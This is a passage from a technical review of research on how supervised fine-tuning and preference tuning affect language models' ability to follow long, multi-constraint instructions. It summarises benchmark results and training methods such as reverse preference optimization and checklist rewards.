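The tuned models fell further partly because they started higher. Under a rule, tuned Llama and tuned Mistral still got better ratings than their base models did with or without one, though tuning helped them less than it did without a rule. Only tuned Qwen ended up worse than its base model. That comparison is rough because the judge rated answers in pairs, and a short answer probably looks worse beside a very thorough one.

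Another possible explanation for some of the base models' stability is that they ignored the rules. A rule against commas shouldn't make a model write less if the model keeps using them. The paper reports how often tuned Llama and tuned Qwen obeyed but gives no such figures for the base models.

Like other comparisons of base and finished models, this one cannot show which stage of training caused the loss. Preference tuning is a plausible cause. If it teaches a model to give long, structured answers, those answers can lose more when a rule disrupts that format. But SFT also teaches a model what an answer looks like, and it could create the same dependence without any preference data. For Olmo 3, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested only the finished model, but running the eight rules on its published SFT and DPO checkpoints as well would show where the loss begins.

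The closest evidence on which training stage does more harm comes from the preliminary analysis in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. Among models built from the same Qwen 2.5 base models, added rules hurt performance more in those trained by SFT on long written-out reasoning than in those trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. SFT may therefore be the more harmful stage, but the reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics rather than preferred answers.

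### The format tax

Asking for a particular output format can also make answers less accurate, even in models trained to follow instructions. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten tuned models problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered either freely or in one of four formats, including JSON, a standard way of passing data between programs. The "tax" is the accuracy lost by using the format.

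All six open models were less accurate on average when they had to use a format, with losses from 0.9 points for Olmo 3.1 32B to 6.6 for Qwen3 8B. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, did slightly better with a format, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. A judge model also rated the writing of five models, including GPT-5-nano, 5 to 16 points lower when they had to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. Removing the markup before grading made little difference.

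Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues contrast this resistance in closed models with GPT-4o-mini's 31% loss. The two results are compatible, because GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Lee and colleagues also found a loss in the older of their closed models. The measures also differ, since a mathematics solution can be much shorter and still be right, while a shorter explanation nearly always covers less. None of the seven models tested with the comma ban is newer than 2025, so current closed models may also resist its effect. Lee and colleagues warn that their four closed models are too few to generalize from.

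Closed models did lose accuracy on a harder test. Fan (2026) had four of them solve difficult mathematics problems inside a long JSON template with fields for each part of the reasoning, as reported in *Capacity, Not Format*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because the length limit cut off its answers. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with enough room to finish. On competition problems, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%.

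Fan also asked for the same parts of the reasoning in ordinary prose. That longer, more detailed prompt lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by almost 9, but Sonnet's by only 0.3. Detailed instructions can make a hard task harder even without a strict format, at least for less capable models.

As with the comma ban, splitting the work into two steps helps. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models answer freely first and then reformat, and Fan recovered 80% to 87% of it for the two weaker models.

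Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. Developers can guarantee valid JSON by blocking every token that would break the format, but this might disturb the model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that most of the loss was already there when the prompt merely requested the format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models and also attributed most of the loss to the prompt and the requested format. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, instead attributes the loss to blocking tokens and not to requesting the format.

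None of this work compares a model before and after preference tuning, so the format tax is not evidence that preference tuning makes models worse at following instructions. The recent closed models avoid the loss on some tasks, but Lee and colleagues could not tell whether that came from training on structured output, post-training more broadly, or scale.

### From one rule to twenty

The questions in the comma experiment had only one or two rules, fewer than a real specification would have. *On the Paradoxical Interference* comes closer to a real specification. It used mathematics problems that eight models had already solved, and required the answers to include between one and sixteen keywords taken from the models' own correct solutions. On average, the models included the keywords over 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems. Accuracy fell mostly over the first five keywords,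 then leveled off. If other rules behave the same way, a request with twenty rules may reduce accuracy little more than one with five.

Long specifications also tend to say what the answer should contain, whereas the 40 questions left that to the model. A model that drops optional detail when it can't use commas might still cover fifteen points the user listed. If it dropped those too, the collapse would be a failure to follow instructions. Counting the points covered at each checkpoint would show whether this happens.

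## Training on short inputs and the use of long supplied text

To follow long, detailed instructions, a model must use the text of its prompt, so training that weakened this ability would make it worse at following them. There is good evidence that SFT can weaken this ability, but the evidence on preference tuning is thinner and more mixed. In the most relevant experiment, preference tuning only on short inputs made a model better at answering questions about long documents but lowered its score on a broader long-document test.

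### Reliance on the prompt rises, then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how models' use of supplied text changed during SFT. They trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on the common SFT datasets Tulu, UltraChat and Alpaca for up to two passes through the data.

The study tested whether answers came from the prompt or from pretraining by using prompts that contradicted what the models had already learned. One test used altered biographies of 500 real people, and another asked 400 questions about invented world events. A third asked for a famous saying with the wrong ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" instead of "fonder". The third test is closest to a constraint in a specification, because the user asks for something unusual and the model strongly tends to write something else.

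In the paper's main example, Llama 2 7B followed the prompt about 30% of the time before SFT, rose to a peak of 60%, and ended at 35%. Its score on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training and then declined, and its score on the sayings rose from 40% to 70% before falling. The same rise and fall appeared with all three models and all three datasets, and explicitly telling the model to trust the prompt over its own knowledge did not prevent this.

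The model's average score on four common benchmarks kept rising long after its use of the prompt had begun to decline. One of the four, SQuAD, is a reading test, but its passages are factually accurate, so a model can often answer correctly from memory.

The figure rose from 30% to 35% over the whole of SFT, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would hide the 25-point fall. The best checkpoint often came well before the end of the first pass through the data.

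### Why the fall happens

Goyal and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why Llama 2 7B made less use of the prompt as it was trained on Alpaca. The first was that the model had memorized facts from the training data that contradicted the test prompts. They removed every example that named a country or capital, about 5% of the data, and tested the model on capitals, but its use of the prompt still fell. The second was that too few training examples included supplied text. Use of the prompt also fell when they trained the model only on examples that included some, about 30% of the total.

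Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the supplied text, by contrast, almost eliminated the fall. The harm therefore seems to come from examples in which the supplied text is redundant. For example, a model asked which country Lionel Messi plays for can ignore a supplied summary of his career and still be right, whereas a model asked to rank players based on a table of scores needs the table.

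The order of events follows from how SFT weights its examples. When a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. Suppose the model starts at 10% on the ranking question and 70% on the Messi question. The pushes are 0.9 and 0.3, so the ranking question has more influence, and training on it moves the model toward using the supplied text. If the model later reaches 98% on the ranking question and 90% on the Messi question, the pushes are 0.02 and 0.10, and the Messi question has five times as much influence. The model can improve further on that question by using its memory, so training now moves it toward doing that.

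Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a transformer with a single layer. Each input has three tokens: a context $c$ ("Bangkok"), a subject $s$ ("Thailand") and a relation $r$ ("capital"). The scores for all possible answers are a weighted sum:

$$z = a_c v_c + a_s v_s + a_r v_r$$

Here $a_c$, $a_s$ and $a_r$ are the attention weights on the three tokens, and each $v$ is the set of answer scores that one token contributes. For a familiar country, the subject predicts the answer better than the context does, but for an unfamiliar one, only the context helps. The first training step shifts attention toward the context because the unfamiliar examples have higher loss. The second step shifts it back toward the subject.

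Now give the model a false context, such as "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital". Let $M^{(t)}$ be the probability of the context's answer after $t$ training steps, divided by the combined probability of that answer and the remembered one. The proof shows that

$$M^{(1)} > M^{(0)} \quad \text{and} \quad M^{(1)} > M^{(2)}.$$

The result holds only if the learning rate is suitable, at least as many training examples need the context as don't, and training changes only the attention weights. Real models are far more complicated. Llama 2 7B's average attention to the supplied text did rise and fall during SFT, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

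All of this concerns SFT. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether a similar problem arises with preference pairs, but it could, since a model can often learn which answer was preferred from features such as layout or fluency, without using most of the prompt.

### The loss that comes with the chat template

*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports a related loss in finished chat models and links it to the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The researchers compared eight open models with their base versions on a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must retrieve one sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Most of the tuned models made more errors than their base versions. Removing the template from the prompt reduced the errors, sometimes below the base model's level.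 This suggests that the tuned models could still find the sentence but were worse at it in the format people use.

The effect was small in the two models with the most detailed results. Llama 2 7B Chat recalled 99.2% of the hidden sentence's keywords with the template and 99.8% without it. The 13B version recalled 92.1% with it and 95.8% without it. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to SFT, but preference tuning may have contributed, since Meta also used it on the Llama 2 chat models.

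With the template in place, the models put less attention on the user's text and more on their own. Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by manually raising the attention on the user's text in selected parts of the network. The 13B model's recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, less than half the gain from removing the template. Its score on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic, fell slightly, from 46.2 to 45.8. Misplaced attention therefore probably explains only part of the template's effect.

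They suggest a similar underlying cause to Goyal and colleagues, which is that few SFT examples require the model to use what the user supplied. They scored each training example by how much attention went from the answer to the user's turns. At their chosen threshold, 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT depended on the user's text, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. These shares depend heavily on the threshold, ranging from 4% to 34% across the stricter and looser ones they tried.

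Their fix was to add a special token to those examples during SFT, and then to every prompt during testing. The token gives the model a signal that the answer depends on the user's text. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with and without the token:

| SFT data | Needle recall, without | Needle recall, with | Chat rating out of 10, without | Chat rating out of 10, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% | 70.1% | 6.49 | 5.74 |
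| UltraChat | 98.5% | 97.3% | 5.71 | 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 73.8% | 92.5% | 5.78 | 6.23 |

The token helped most where recall was poor. It also raised SQuAD scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. But the largest gain in recall came with the largest fall in the chat rating. Wang and colleagues suspect that the token also picks up other traits of the examples that carry it, especially when there are few such examples.

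The first two rows of the table also suggest that the length of the training inputs matters less than expected. Conversations in ShareGPT and UltraChat are about equally long, averaging 1,568 and 1,437 tokens, yet recall without the token was 33.8% after training on ShareGPT and 98.5% after training on UltraChat. The datasets differ in many ways, but UltraChat has the larger share of examples that depend on the user's text. Goyal and colleagues' filtering experiment also suggests that this dependence matters. The harm from training on a prompt may depend less on its length than on how much of it the model needs in order to answer.

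### Preference tuning on short inputs alone

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that SFT on short inputs alone caused significant regressions in the long-input abilities the model had gained in pretraining, so Meta added long data amounting to about 0.1% of the mix. DPO on short inputs alone did not harm these abilities as long as the SFT model was already good at long-input tasks. Meta's researchers suspected this was because DPO ran for fewer training steps than SFT.

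Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *SoLoPO*. They took questions that require facts from several documents and built two inputs for each. The short one, averaging 1,100 tokens, contained the relevant documents. The long one, averaging 7,500 tokens, mixed them with unrelated documents. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 32 answers to each short input, and the researchers paired an answer that contained the correct response with one that did not. They collected 5,000 pairs from the short inputs and another 5,000 from the long ones.

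| Training | LongBench v1 questions | RULER questions | LongBench v2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 44.0 | 29.3 | 74.2 |
| SFT, short inputs | 38.6 | 48.7 | 30.8 | 72.2 |
| SFT, long inputs | 45.3 | 59.5 | 30.0 | 71.5 |
| DPO, short inputs | 43.2 | 56.6 | 25.5 | 75.1 |
| DPO, long inputs | 46.9 | 62.2 | 29.7 | 75.3 |
| SoLoPO with DPO | 47.8 | 62.8 | 35.2 | 74.0 |

DPO on short inputs alone clearly improved the model's answers to questions about documents. On RULER, a synthetic test, the score rose from 34.6 to 46.9 even with inputs of 32,000 tokens, almost 30 times the average length in training. Training on long inputs produced larger gains. The LongBench v1 scores are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on that test.

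On LongBench v2, which covers a wider range of tasks, DPO on short inputs alone lowered the score by 3.8 points. The reported margins of error are about one point, so the drop looks real. It left the model at roughly 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

The short training inputs may not have caused the drop. If they had, the score should have fallen most on the longest documents, but it fell by 7.2 points on documents under 32,000 words and by 3.3 on those over 128,000. Results from two other preference methods, SimPO and ORPO, also give little support to that explanation. With SimPO, the score dropped to 24.6 after short inputs and 25.4 after long ones. With ORPO, it stayed at 29.3 after short inputs and dropped to 26.6 after long ones. The cause could be training on 5,000 examples of one narrow task, whatever their length. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such loss, and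 ORPO with only short inputs raised its LongBench v2 score from 32.5 to 33.7.

This experiment also does not reproduce Meta's contrast between the stages. SFT on short inputs did not lower scores on the three long-document tests, though it lowered the IFEval score by two points. One likely reason is that the short inputs were unusually good training material, since they were several times longer than the typical prompt in public preference data and the correct answer always depended on the documents. Preference tuning on ordinary chat would be a harder test of whether short data does harm.

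Sun and colleagues' own method, SoLoPO, keeps DPO on the short inputs and adds a penalty:

$$\big|\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x_{\text{short}}) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x_{\text{long}})\big|$$

The penalty grows when surrounding the relevant documents with unrelated ones changes the probability the model gives the chosen answer $y_c$. With this penalty, DPO raised the LongBench v2 score to 35.2, the best result in the table, whereas without it DPO had lowered the score.

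Training on long inputs does not guarantee improvement either. In *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model answered the same instruction twice, once with a short excerpt that contained the necessary information and once with the whole document. Training then used the whole document as input and the excerpt-based answer as the chosen one. Ordinary DPO on this data raised Mistral 7B's average on ∞Bench, a test with inputs of over 100,000 tokens, from 13.8 to 25.6, but slightly lowered its RULER average, from 66.4 to 65.6. It also substantially reduced performance on short tasks.

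Chen and colleagues blame DPO's frozen reference copy, which handled long documents poorly and so was a poor reference point for training. LongPO replaces the copy's probabilities with those it gives when supplied with only the excerpt. That change raised the two averages to 39.3 and 86.1 and preserved performance on short tasks. Because the training inputs were long, these results don't test short-only tuning, but they show that the details of the preference method can matter as much as the length of the data.

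### Fading as the answer gets longer

A model might also miss requirements in a long prompt for a reason unrelated to post-training. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found that a prompt's influence on a model's internal state fades as more text follows it, and that this effect appears very early in pretraining.

Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and measured the difference between the model's internal states at each point in the passage. Since the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. After $t$ tokens of the passage, the difference was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of the trained models. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference shrinks to a quarter of its size each time $t$ increases tenfold.

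The main cause is dilution of attention. If a model spread its attention evenly across tokens, a prompt of $P$ tokens would receive $P/(P+t)$ of it after $t$ further tokens. A long prompt keeps a larger total share than a short one, but each clause in it gets less. After 1,000 tokens of output, a 20-token clause would get 1.8% of the attention in a 100-token prompt and 1% in a 1,000-token specification. Trained models don't spread their attention evenly, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

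In Pythia 160M, a small model with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, $\alpha$ in the second-to-last layer rose from 0.41 at training step 128 to 0.68 at step 512, and was 0.66 at the end of pretraining (step 143,000). Nearly all of the fading therefore developed in the first 1% of pretraining, long before any tuning on short requests would take place.

Xiang then increased the attention on the prompt to offset the dilution. In Pythia 160M, this slowed the fading substantially but made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. It also helped two small tuned models follow a single instruction. When told to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 31% of its long answers entirely in French without the boost and 94% with a moderate boost. Boosting raised the larger 1.5B model's rate from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but that model also wrote about the instruction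 itself much more often.

This explanation does not rule out a further effect of preference tuning. Xiang measured how fast a prompt's influence fades only in models without post-training, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and left open whether tuning changes that rate. The text after each prompt was also unrelated to it, whereas a real answer carries some of the prompt's influence forward. Once a model has written two paragraphs in French, those paragraphs make a third in French more likely. British spelling should persist in the same way. This effect does not help a model follow an instruction to end with a question, because nothing in the answer reflects that instruction until the last line.

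Fading could, however, make preference tuning look worse than it is. Tuning often makes answers longer, and tuning on some of Olmo 3's preference data probably had this effect. A longer answer puts more text between the prompt and the final paragraphs, so a tuned model could miss more of the requirements that apply there, even if it used the prompt as well as before at any given distance.

### Finding a fact and obeying thirty clauses

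Most of these tests measure whether a model can find a fact in a long text and use it. To follow a specification, a model must also act on everything it finds, and getting better at one skill does not always improve the other. LongPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 27.1 to 40.5 on ∞Bench and from 72.2 to 81.6 on RULER. But the model's score went from 5.80 to 5.75 on LongBench-Chat, where GPT-4 grades how well a model follows instructions about long documents. Mistral 7B did improve on LongBench-Chat, from 4.10 to 5.42, but it started much lower.

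Goyal and colleagues saw a similar split when they tried to keep the model from using the prompt less. They added passages with swapped names and facts to Alpaca, increasing its size by 10%, so that the model would learn to rely on the prompt over its memory. The model then scored higher on the altered biographies, but it got no better at following a surprising instruction, which was to give a famous saying the ending the user had asked for. The extra data also lowered its SQuAD score from 76% to 62%.

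A more basic reason SoLoPO's gains may not carry over to specifications is that the method depends on a shorter version of the input that contains everything relevant. A good specification has no such version because every clause is relevant. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that when the whole input is relevant, the short and long versions are identical and their method becomes essentially ordinary preference tuning.

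A needle test is also much easier than following a specification, because a model does well by ignoring nearly all of the text. A model that finds the right sentence 98% of the time gets an almost perfect score. If the same model had a 98% chance of finding each clause in a thirty-clause brief, and the misses were independent, it would find all thirty in only 55% of briefs, and it would still have to satisfy them.

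## Preference training on requests with many constraints

If preference tuning makes models worse at following long specifications because its training requests are short and simple, then training on requests with many constraints should help. Several groups have tried this since 2024, and most report clear gains over ordinary DPO. Some papers omit the starting checkpoint's score, so those papers don't show whether ordinary DPO made constraint following worse or only improved it less. Most of the starting models had already been preference-tuned, so these studies measure the effect of a further round.

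### Length limits

Word limits are the simplest case, because judges prefer longer answers and models trained on their judgments learn to exceed the limits. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) added length limits to the requests in existing preference pairs. If the preferred answer was over the limit and the other was under it, they swapped the labels. Models trained on these pairs did better than standard ones on requests with length limits.

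Swapping labels can lower general answer quality. *Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several constraints at once and compared it with ordinary DPO, using answers that people had ranked. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 56.3% on IFEval with the extended method, against 49.3% with ordinary DPO. But it scored lower on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates general answer quality out of ten (6.99 against 7.26). This is probably because a swapped pair trains the model toward an answer that people had judged worse.

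Their own method mostly avoids this by also comparing how well the same answer fits two different requests. For example, a 150-word answer fits a request for under 200 words better than a request for under 100. The model trained with these added comparisons scored 57.5% on IFEval and 7.22 on MT-Bench.

They also trained reward models and tested them on pairs whose requests had added constraints. Reward models trained on the ordinary pairs ranked 64% to 69% of these correctly (chance is 50%), while those trained with the new method ranked 92% to 94% correctly. Ordinary training therefore produces reward models that give only weak guidance about constraints.

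The tables contain no scores for the starting models, so they can't show whether ordinary DPO did harm. After ordinary DPO, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 67.0% on IFEval. Without further training, the same model scored 71.7% in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) and 78.2% when Geng and colleagues measured it. DPO may have lowered the score, but the three groups scored the model in different ways.

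### Why one overall preference is a weak signal

Take the five-constraint request for a description of a water bottle, and suppose a model writes two answers:

| Constraint | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 words | met | missed |
| Mentions the two-year guarantee | met | missed |
| British spelling | met | missed |
| Avoids the word "perfect" | missed | met |
| Ends with a question | missed | met |

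A judge who counts constraints prefers A by three to two. DPO then makes all of A more likely relative to B, including its use of "perfect" and its missing question. Training on this pair pushes the model in the right direction on three constraints and the wrong direction on two.

Over many pairs, the pushes toward violating a constraint are partly canceled out, because an answer that meets the constraint wins more often than it loses. But this advantage shrinks as requests include more constraints. Suppose that each answer meets each constraint half the time, independently, and that the judge always picks the answer that meets more constraints. Among pairs that differ on a particular constraint and do not tie overall, the answer that meets it wins about 80% of the time with five constraints, but only about 60% of the time with thirty. So even training data that includes long requests can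 provide only a weak signal about each constraint.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, measured how common such mixed pairs are. They sampled five answers to each of 5,000 requests from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint in only 63% of the resulting pairs. One remedy is to use only pairs whose chosen answer meets every constraint, but these were available in 59% of cases with fewer than five constraints and in only 23% of cases with five or more.

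### Reversing the constraints that an answer missed

Huang and colleagues' solution is to change the request instead of the answer. Reverse preference optimization (RPO) works as follows:

1. A judge model checks each sampled answer against every constraint separately.
2. The researchers take any two answers that differ on at least one constraint and treat one as the chosen answer.
3. A language model rewrites each constraint that the chosen answer missed into its opposite, so that the chosen answer meets the whole request.
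4. The model trains on the two answers with the rewritten request.
5. The researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 with the other answer as the chosen one.

In the water-bottle example, with A as the chosen answer, the rewritten request asks for the word "perfect" and forbids ending with a question. A now meets all five constraints and B meets none, so A's lead grows from one constraint to five. With B as the chosen answer, the rewritten request reverses the other three constraints instead, so B meets all five and A meets none. The training data then contains the same two answers ranked in opposite orders, and the model can rank them correctly in both cases only by using the constraints in the request.

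The loss is the DPO loss with one extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)] - \gamma g\big)$$

Here the $\Delta$ terms use the rewritten request, $g$ is the number of constraints on which the two answers differ, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. When the answers differ on more constraints, the gap between the two changes in log-probability must be wider before the loss becomes small.

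Huang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multi-turn conversations. In SysBench, instructions from a chatbot's operator apply to all five turns. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns. Each score below is an average of several measures, including the per-constraint and all-constraint rates.

| Model | SysBench, start | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, RPO | Multi-IF, start | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, RPO |
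|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

For the smaller Llama model, RPO beat DPO by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. Ordinary DPO raised every model's SysBench score by 6 to 10 points and left Multi-IF scores about the same, so it did not weaken constraint following here. SFT on answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered all four models' Multi-IF scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points.

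The SysBench gains are partly due to the benchmark's similarity to the training data, which also consisted of conversations under an operator's instructions. On Multi-IF, which is less like the training data, RPO improved on the starting models by about three points.

When both methods used 5,000 pairs, the 8B model's all-constraint rate on SysBench was 70.9% after RPO and 66.7% after DPO, so RPO's advantage did not come from having more data. Reversal accounts for roughly two thirds of the lead over DPO, since the SysBench average was still 65.5 without the extra term ($\gamma$ set to zero).

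Reversal doesn't work for every constraint. When annotators checked 500 reversed constraints, 8.4% were unacceptable and another 2.4% had no usable opposite. One common mistake was an opposite that was too narrow. For example, "end with an exclamation mark" became "end with a period", but an answer ending in a question mark breaks both. A constraint such as "the target audience is high school girls" has no clear opposite. Real briefs often specify an audience or a purpose, so they probably contain more constraints like this than the training data did.

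### Requests that partly overlap

A reversed constraint conflicts completely with the original, so no answer can meet both. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that models also need training on smaller changes. "Under 60 words" might become "under 80 words", which every answer that meets the original also meets, or "between 50 and 70 words", which only some do. Their pairs cover these cases as well as complete conflicts. A separate program checks each constraint, and a chosen answer has to pass all of them.

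They trained two models on 12,000 pairs built from IFEval requests and compared the results with other ways of building preference data. The table shows all-constraint rates on two tests that did not supply the training requests:

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B, IFBench | Qwen 2.5 7B, FollowBench | Llama 3.1 8B, IFBench | Llama 3.1 8B, FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.5 | 50.9 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
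| DPO, passing answers over failing ones | 24.8 | 46.2 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
| DPO, AutoIF data | 31.3 | 52.5 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| Online DPO, SPAR data | 33.7 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 43.7 |
| DPO, cross-relational data | 32.0 | 55.4 | 36.4 | 55.1 |

The second row shows the simplest remedy, which is to sample answers to requests with constraints, check them, and prefer one that passes to one that fails. It lowered the FollowBench score of both models by 4.7 points. SPAR, in which the model searches for corrections to its own failed answers, raised Qwen's IFBench score by 7 points but lowered its FollowBench score by 21. In both cases, training designed to improve constraint following eroded it on FollowBench.

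Unlike IFBench, FollowBench adds constraints one at a time, includes requirements on content and style, and uses a judge model, which makes it more like a real specification. A model can evidently get better at following checkable constraints while getting worse at following others.

How the researchers paired the answers may also explain some of the damage. In the simple pass-over-fail version, DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the chosen answers and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, so the model could lower its loss by imitating DeepSeek's style, whether or not it followed the constraints. In the cross-relational data, DeepSeek wrote both answers, so style was less useful for telling them apart.

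These losses are somewhat uncertain because Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and published the scores without error margins. Their headline result also overstates the benefit of their own method. Qwen's IFEval score rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, but the 108 held-out test requests came from the same set as the training data. The FollowBench gains of 4.5 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Llama are a better guide to the method's benefit.

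### Checklists and expert rubrics

Another remedy is to replace the single preference label with a checklist reward, which scores each requirement separately and combines the scores. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a checklist for each request, then judge models and small programs to score answers on each item. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way raised its scores by 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench (another test of detailed instructions) and 3 on Arena-Hard, which measures general quality.

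It improved results on all five benchmarks, while every other method in the comparison, including training with conventional reward models, failed to improve on at least one. This does not show that ordinary preference tuning made the model worse overall.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, used much longer lists, written by people. Their company, Surge AI, had experts write 1,000 training requests for tasks such as business writing and scheduling, each with 10 to 40 criteria and a median of 19. The reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets:

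$$r = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s_c$$

Here $C$ is the set of criteria for a request, and $s_c$ is 1 if the judge model finds that the answer meets criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria gets a reward of 0.93, and one that meets 15 gets 0.5. Every additional criterion met raises the reward, even if the answer still misses others.

This depends on the judge applying each criterion correctly. The experts therefore edited a sample answer so that the correct verdict on a criterion changed, then checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One instruction to avoid alliteration needed rewording because the judge had counted "his heart" as alliteration.

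The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on about 900 of the requests. On the rest, its per-constraint rate rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% of a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger that did not receive this training. It also improved on two tests written by other groups, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. All the training requests had a single turn, but the largest gain, from 23.6% to 45.7%, was on the part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model keeps following instructions from earlier in a conversation.

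This is the strongest evidence in this section that training on long specifications helps with other long requests. However, it comes from one training run, and the only baseline was the untrained model. Without a second baseline that used ordinary preference tuning on the same 900 requests, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from the requests.

If misses were independent, the trained model, which meets each criterion 73.4% of the time, would meet all 19 in only about 0.3% of requests. The paper does not report how often it actually met all of them. On the public version of the test, the best model in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion in 40.4% of requests.

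Training on requests with many constraints doesn't always improve scores on other benchmarks. *LIFT* includes a training set of document-writing tasks that can have dozens of constraints, and a judge checks for the required content. Training Qwen2.5-7B on this set raised its score on the matching benchmark from 42.3% to 82.2%, but raised its scores on two outside tests, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, by only 0.9 and 0.3 points. The model, the tasks and the source of the criteria all differ from those in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, so the reason for the weaker transfer is unclear.

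### How hard the training requests should be

The most direct test of whether adding constraints to requests helps would change only the number of constraints. Kim and colleagues came closest to this. They generated 48,000 requests averaging about 70 to 100 words, each with four, five or six constraints that a program could check. They sampled 64 answers to each request from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained the same model with DPO. In the runs below, the chosen answer missed one constraint and the rejected answer missed three. The scores are all-constraint rates, and the test constraints differed in type from the training constraints.

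| Constraints per training request | IFEval | Four-constraint test | Five-constraint test | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.7 | 27.8 | 14.2 | 7.3 |
| Four | 79.4 | 39.2 | 22.0 | 14.8 |
| Five | 78.6 | 37.7 | 21.4 | 13.6 |
| Six | 76.7 | 36.2 | 20.0 | 12.9 |

Training on requests with four constraints generally worked best, even when the model was tested on requests with six. This suggests that a model doesn't need to practice on requests as long as the ones it will face. But in one comparison that built its preference pairs by tree search, training on four and on six constraints gave almost the same score on the six-constraint test (14.4% and 14.5%).

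Every version of DPO beat the starting model by a wide margin, so the hardest requests still produced a gain, though a smaller one. SFT on the chosen answers helped much less. In a related pair of runs, SFT left the six-constraint score at 7.1%, while DPO on the same data raised it to 13.6%.

Difficulty may be only part of the explanation. The two answers in each pair always differed by two constraints, which is half of a four-constraint request but only a third of a six-constraint one. Kim and colleagues' other experiments show that the size of this difference matters. With four-constraint requests and a perfect chosen answer, the IFEval score was 79.2% when the rejected answer missed three constraints and 74.1% when it missed one. Huang and colleagues also got their weakest results from pairs that differed on a single constraint.

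That is surprising, because a pair that differs on one constraint should make it clearest which constraint mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that a single mistake by the judge model can reverse the order of such a pair. But this can't explain the result from Kim and colleagues, who used programs to do the checking. A better explanation may be that two separately written answers differ in many other ways, so one constraint is a small part of the contrast. Consistent with this, the same kind of pair worked better when both answers shared an opening, with the IFEval score rising from 76.7% to 79.6% and the six-constraint score from 12.9% to 15.0%. But one-constraint contrasts can also help without a shared opening, as Tülu 3's Persona IF data did.

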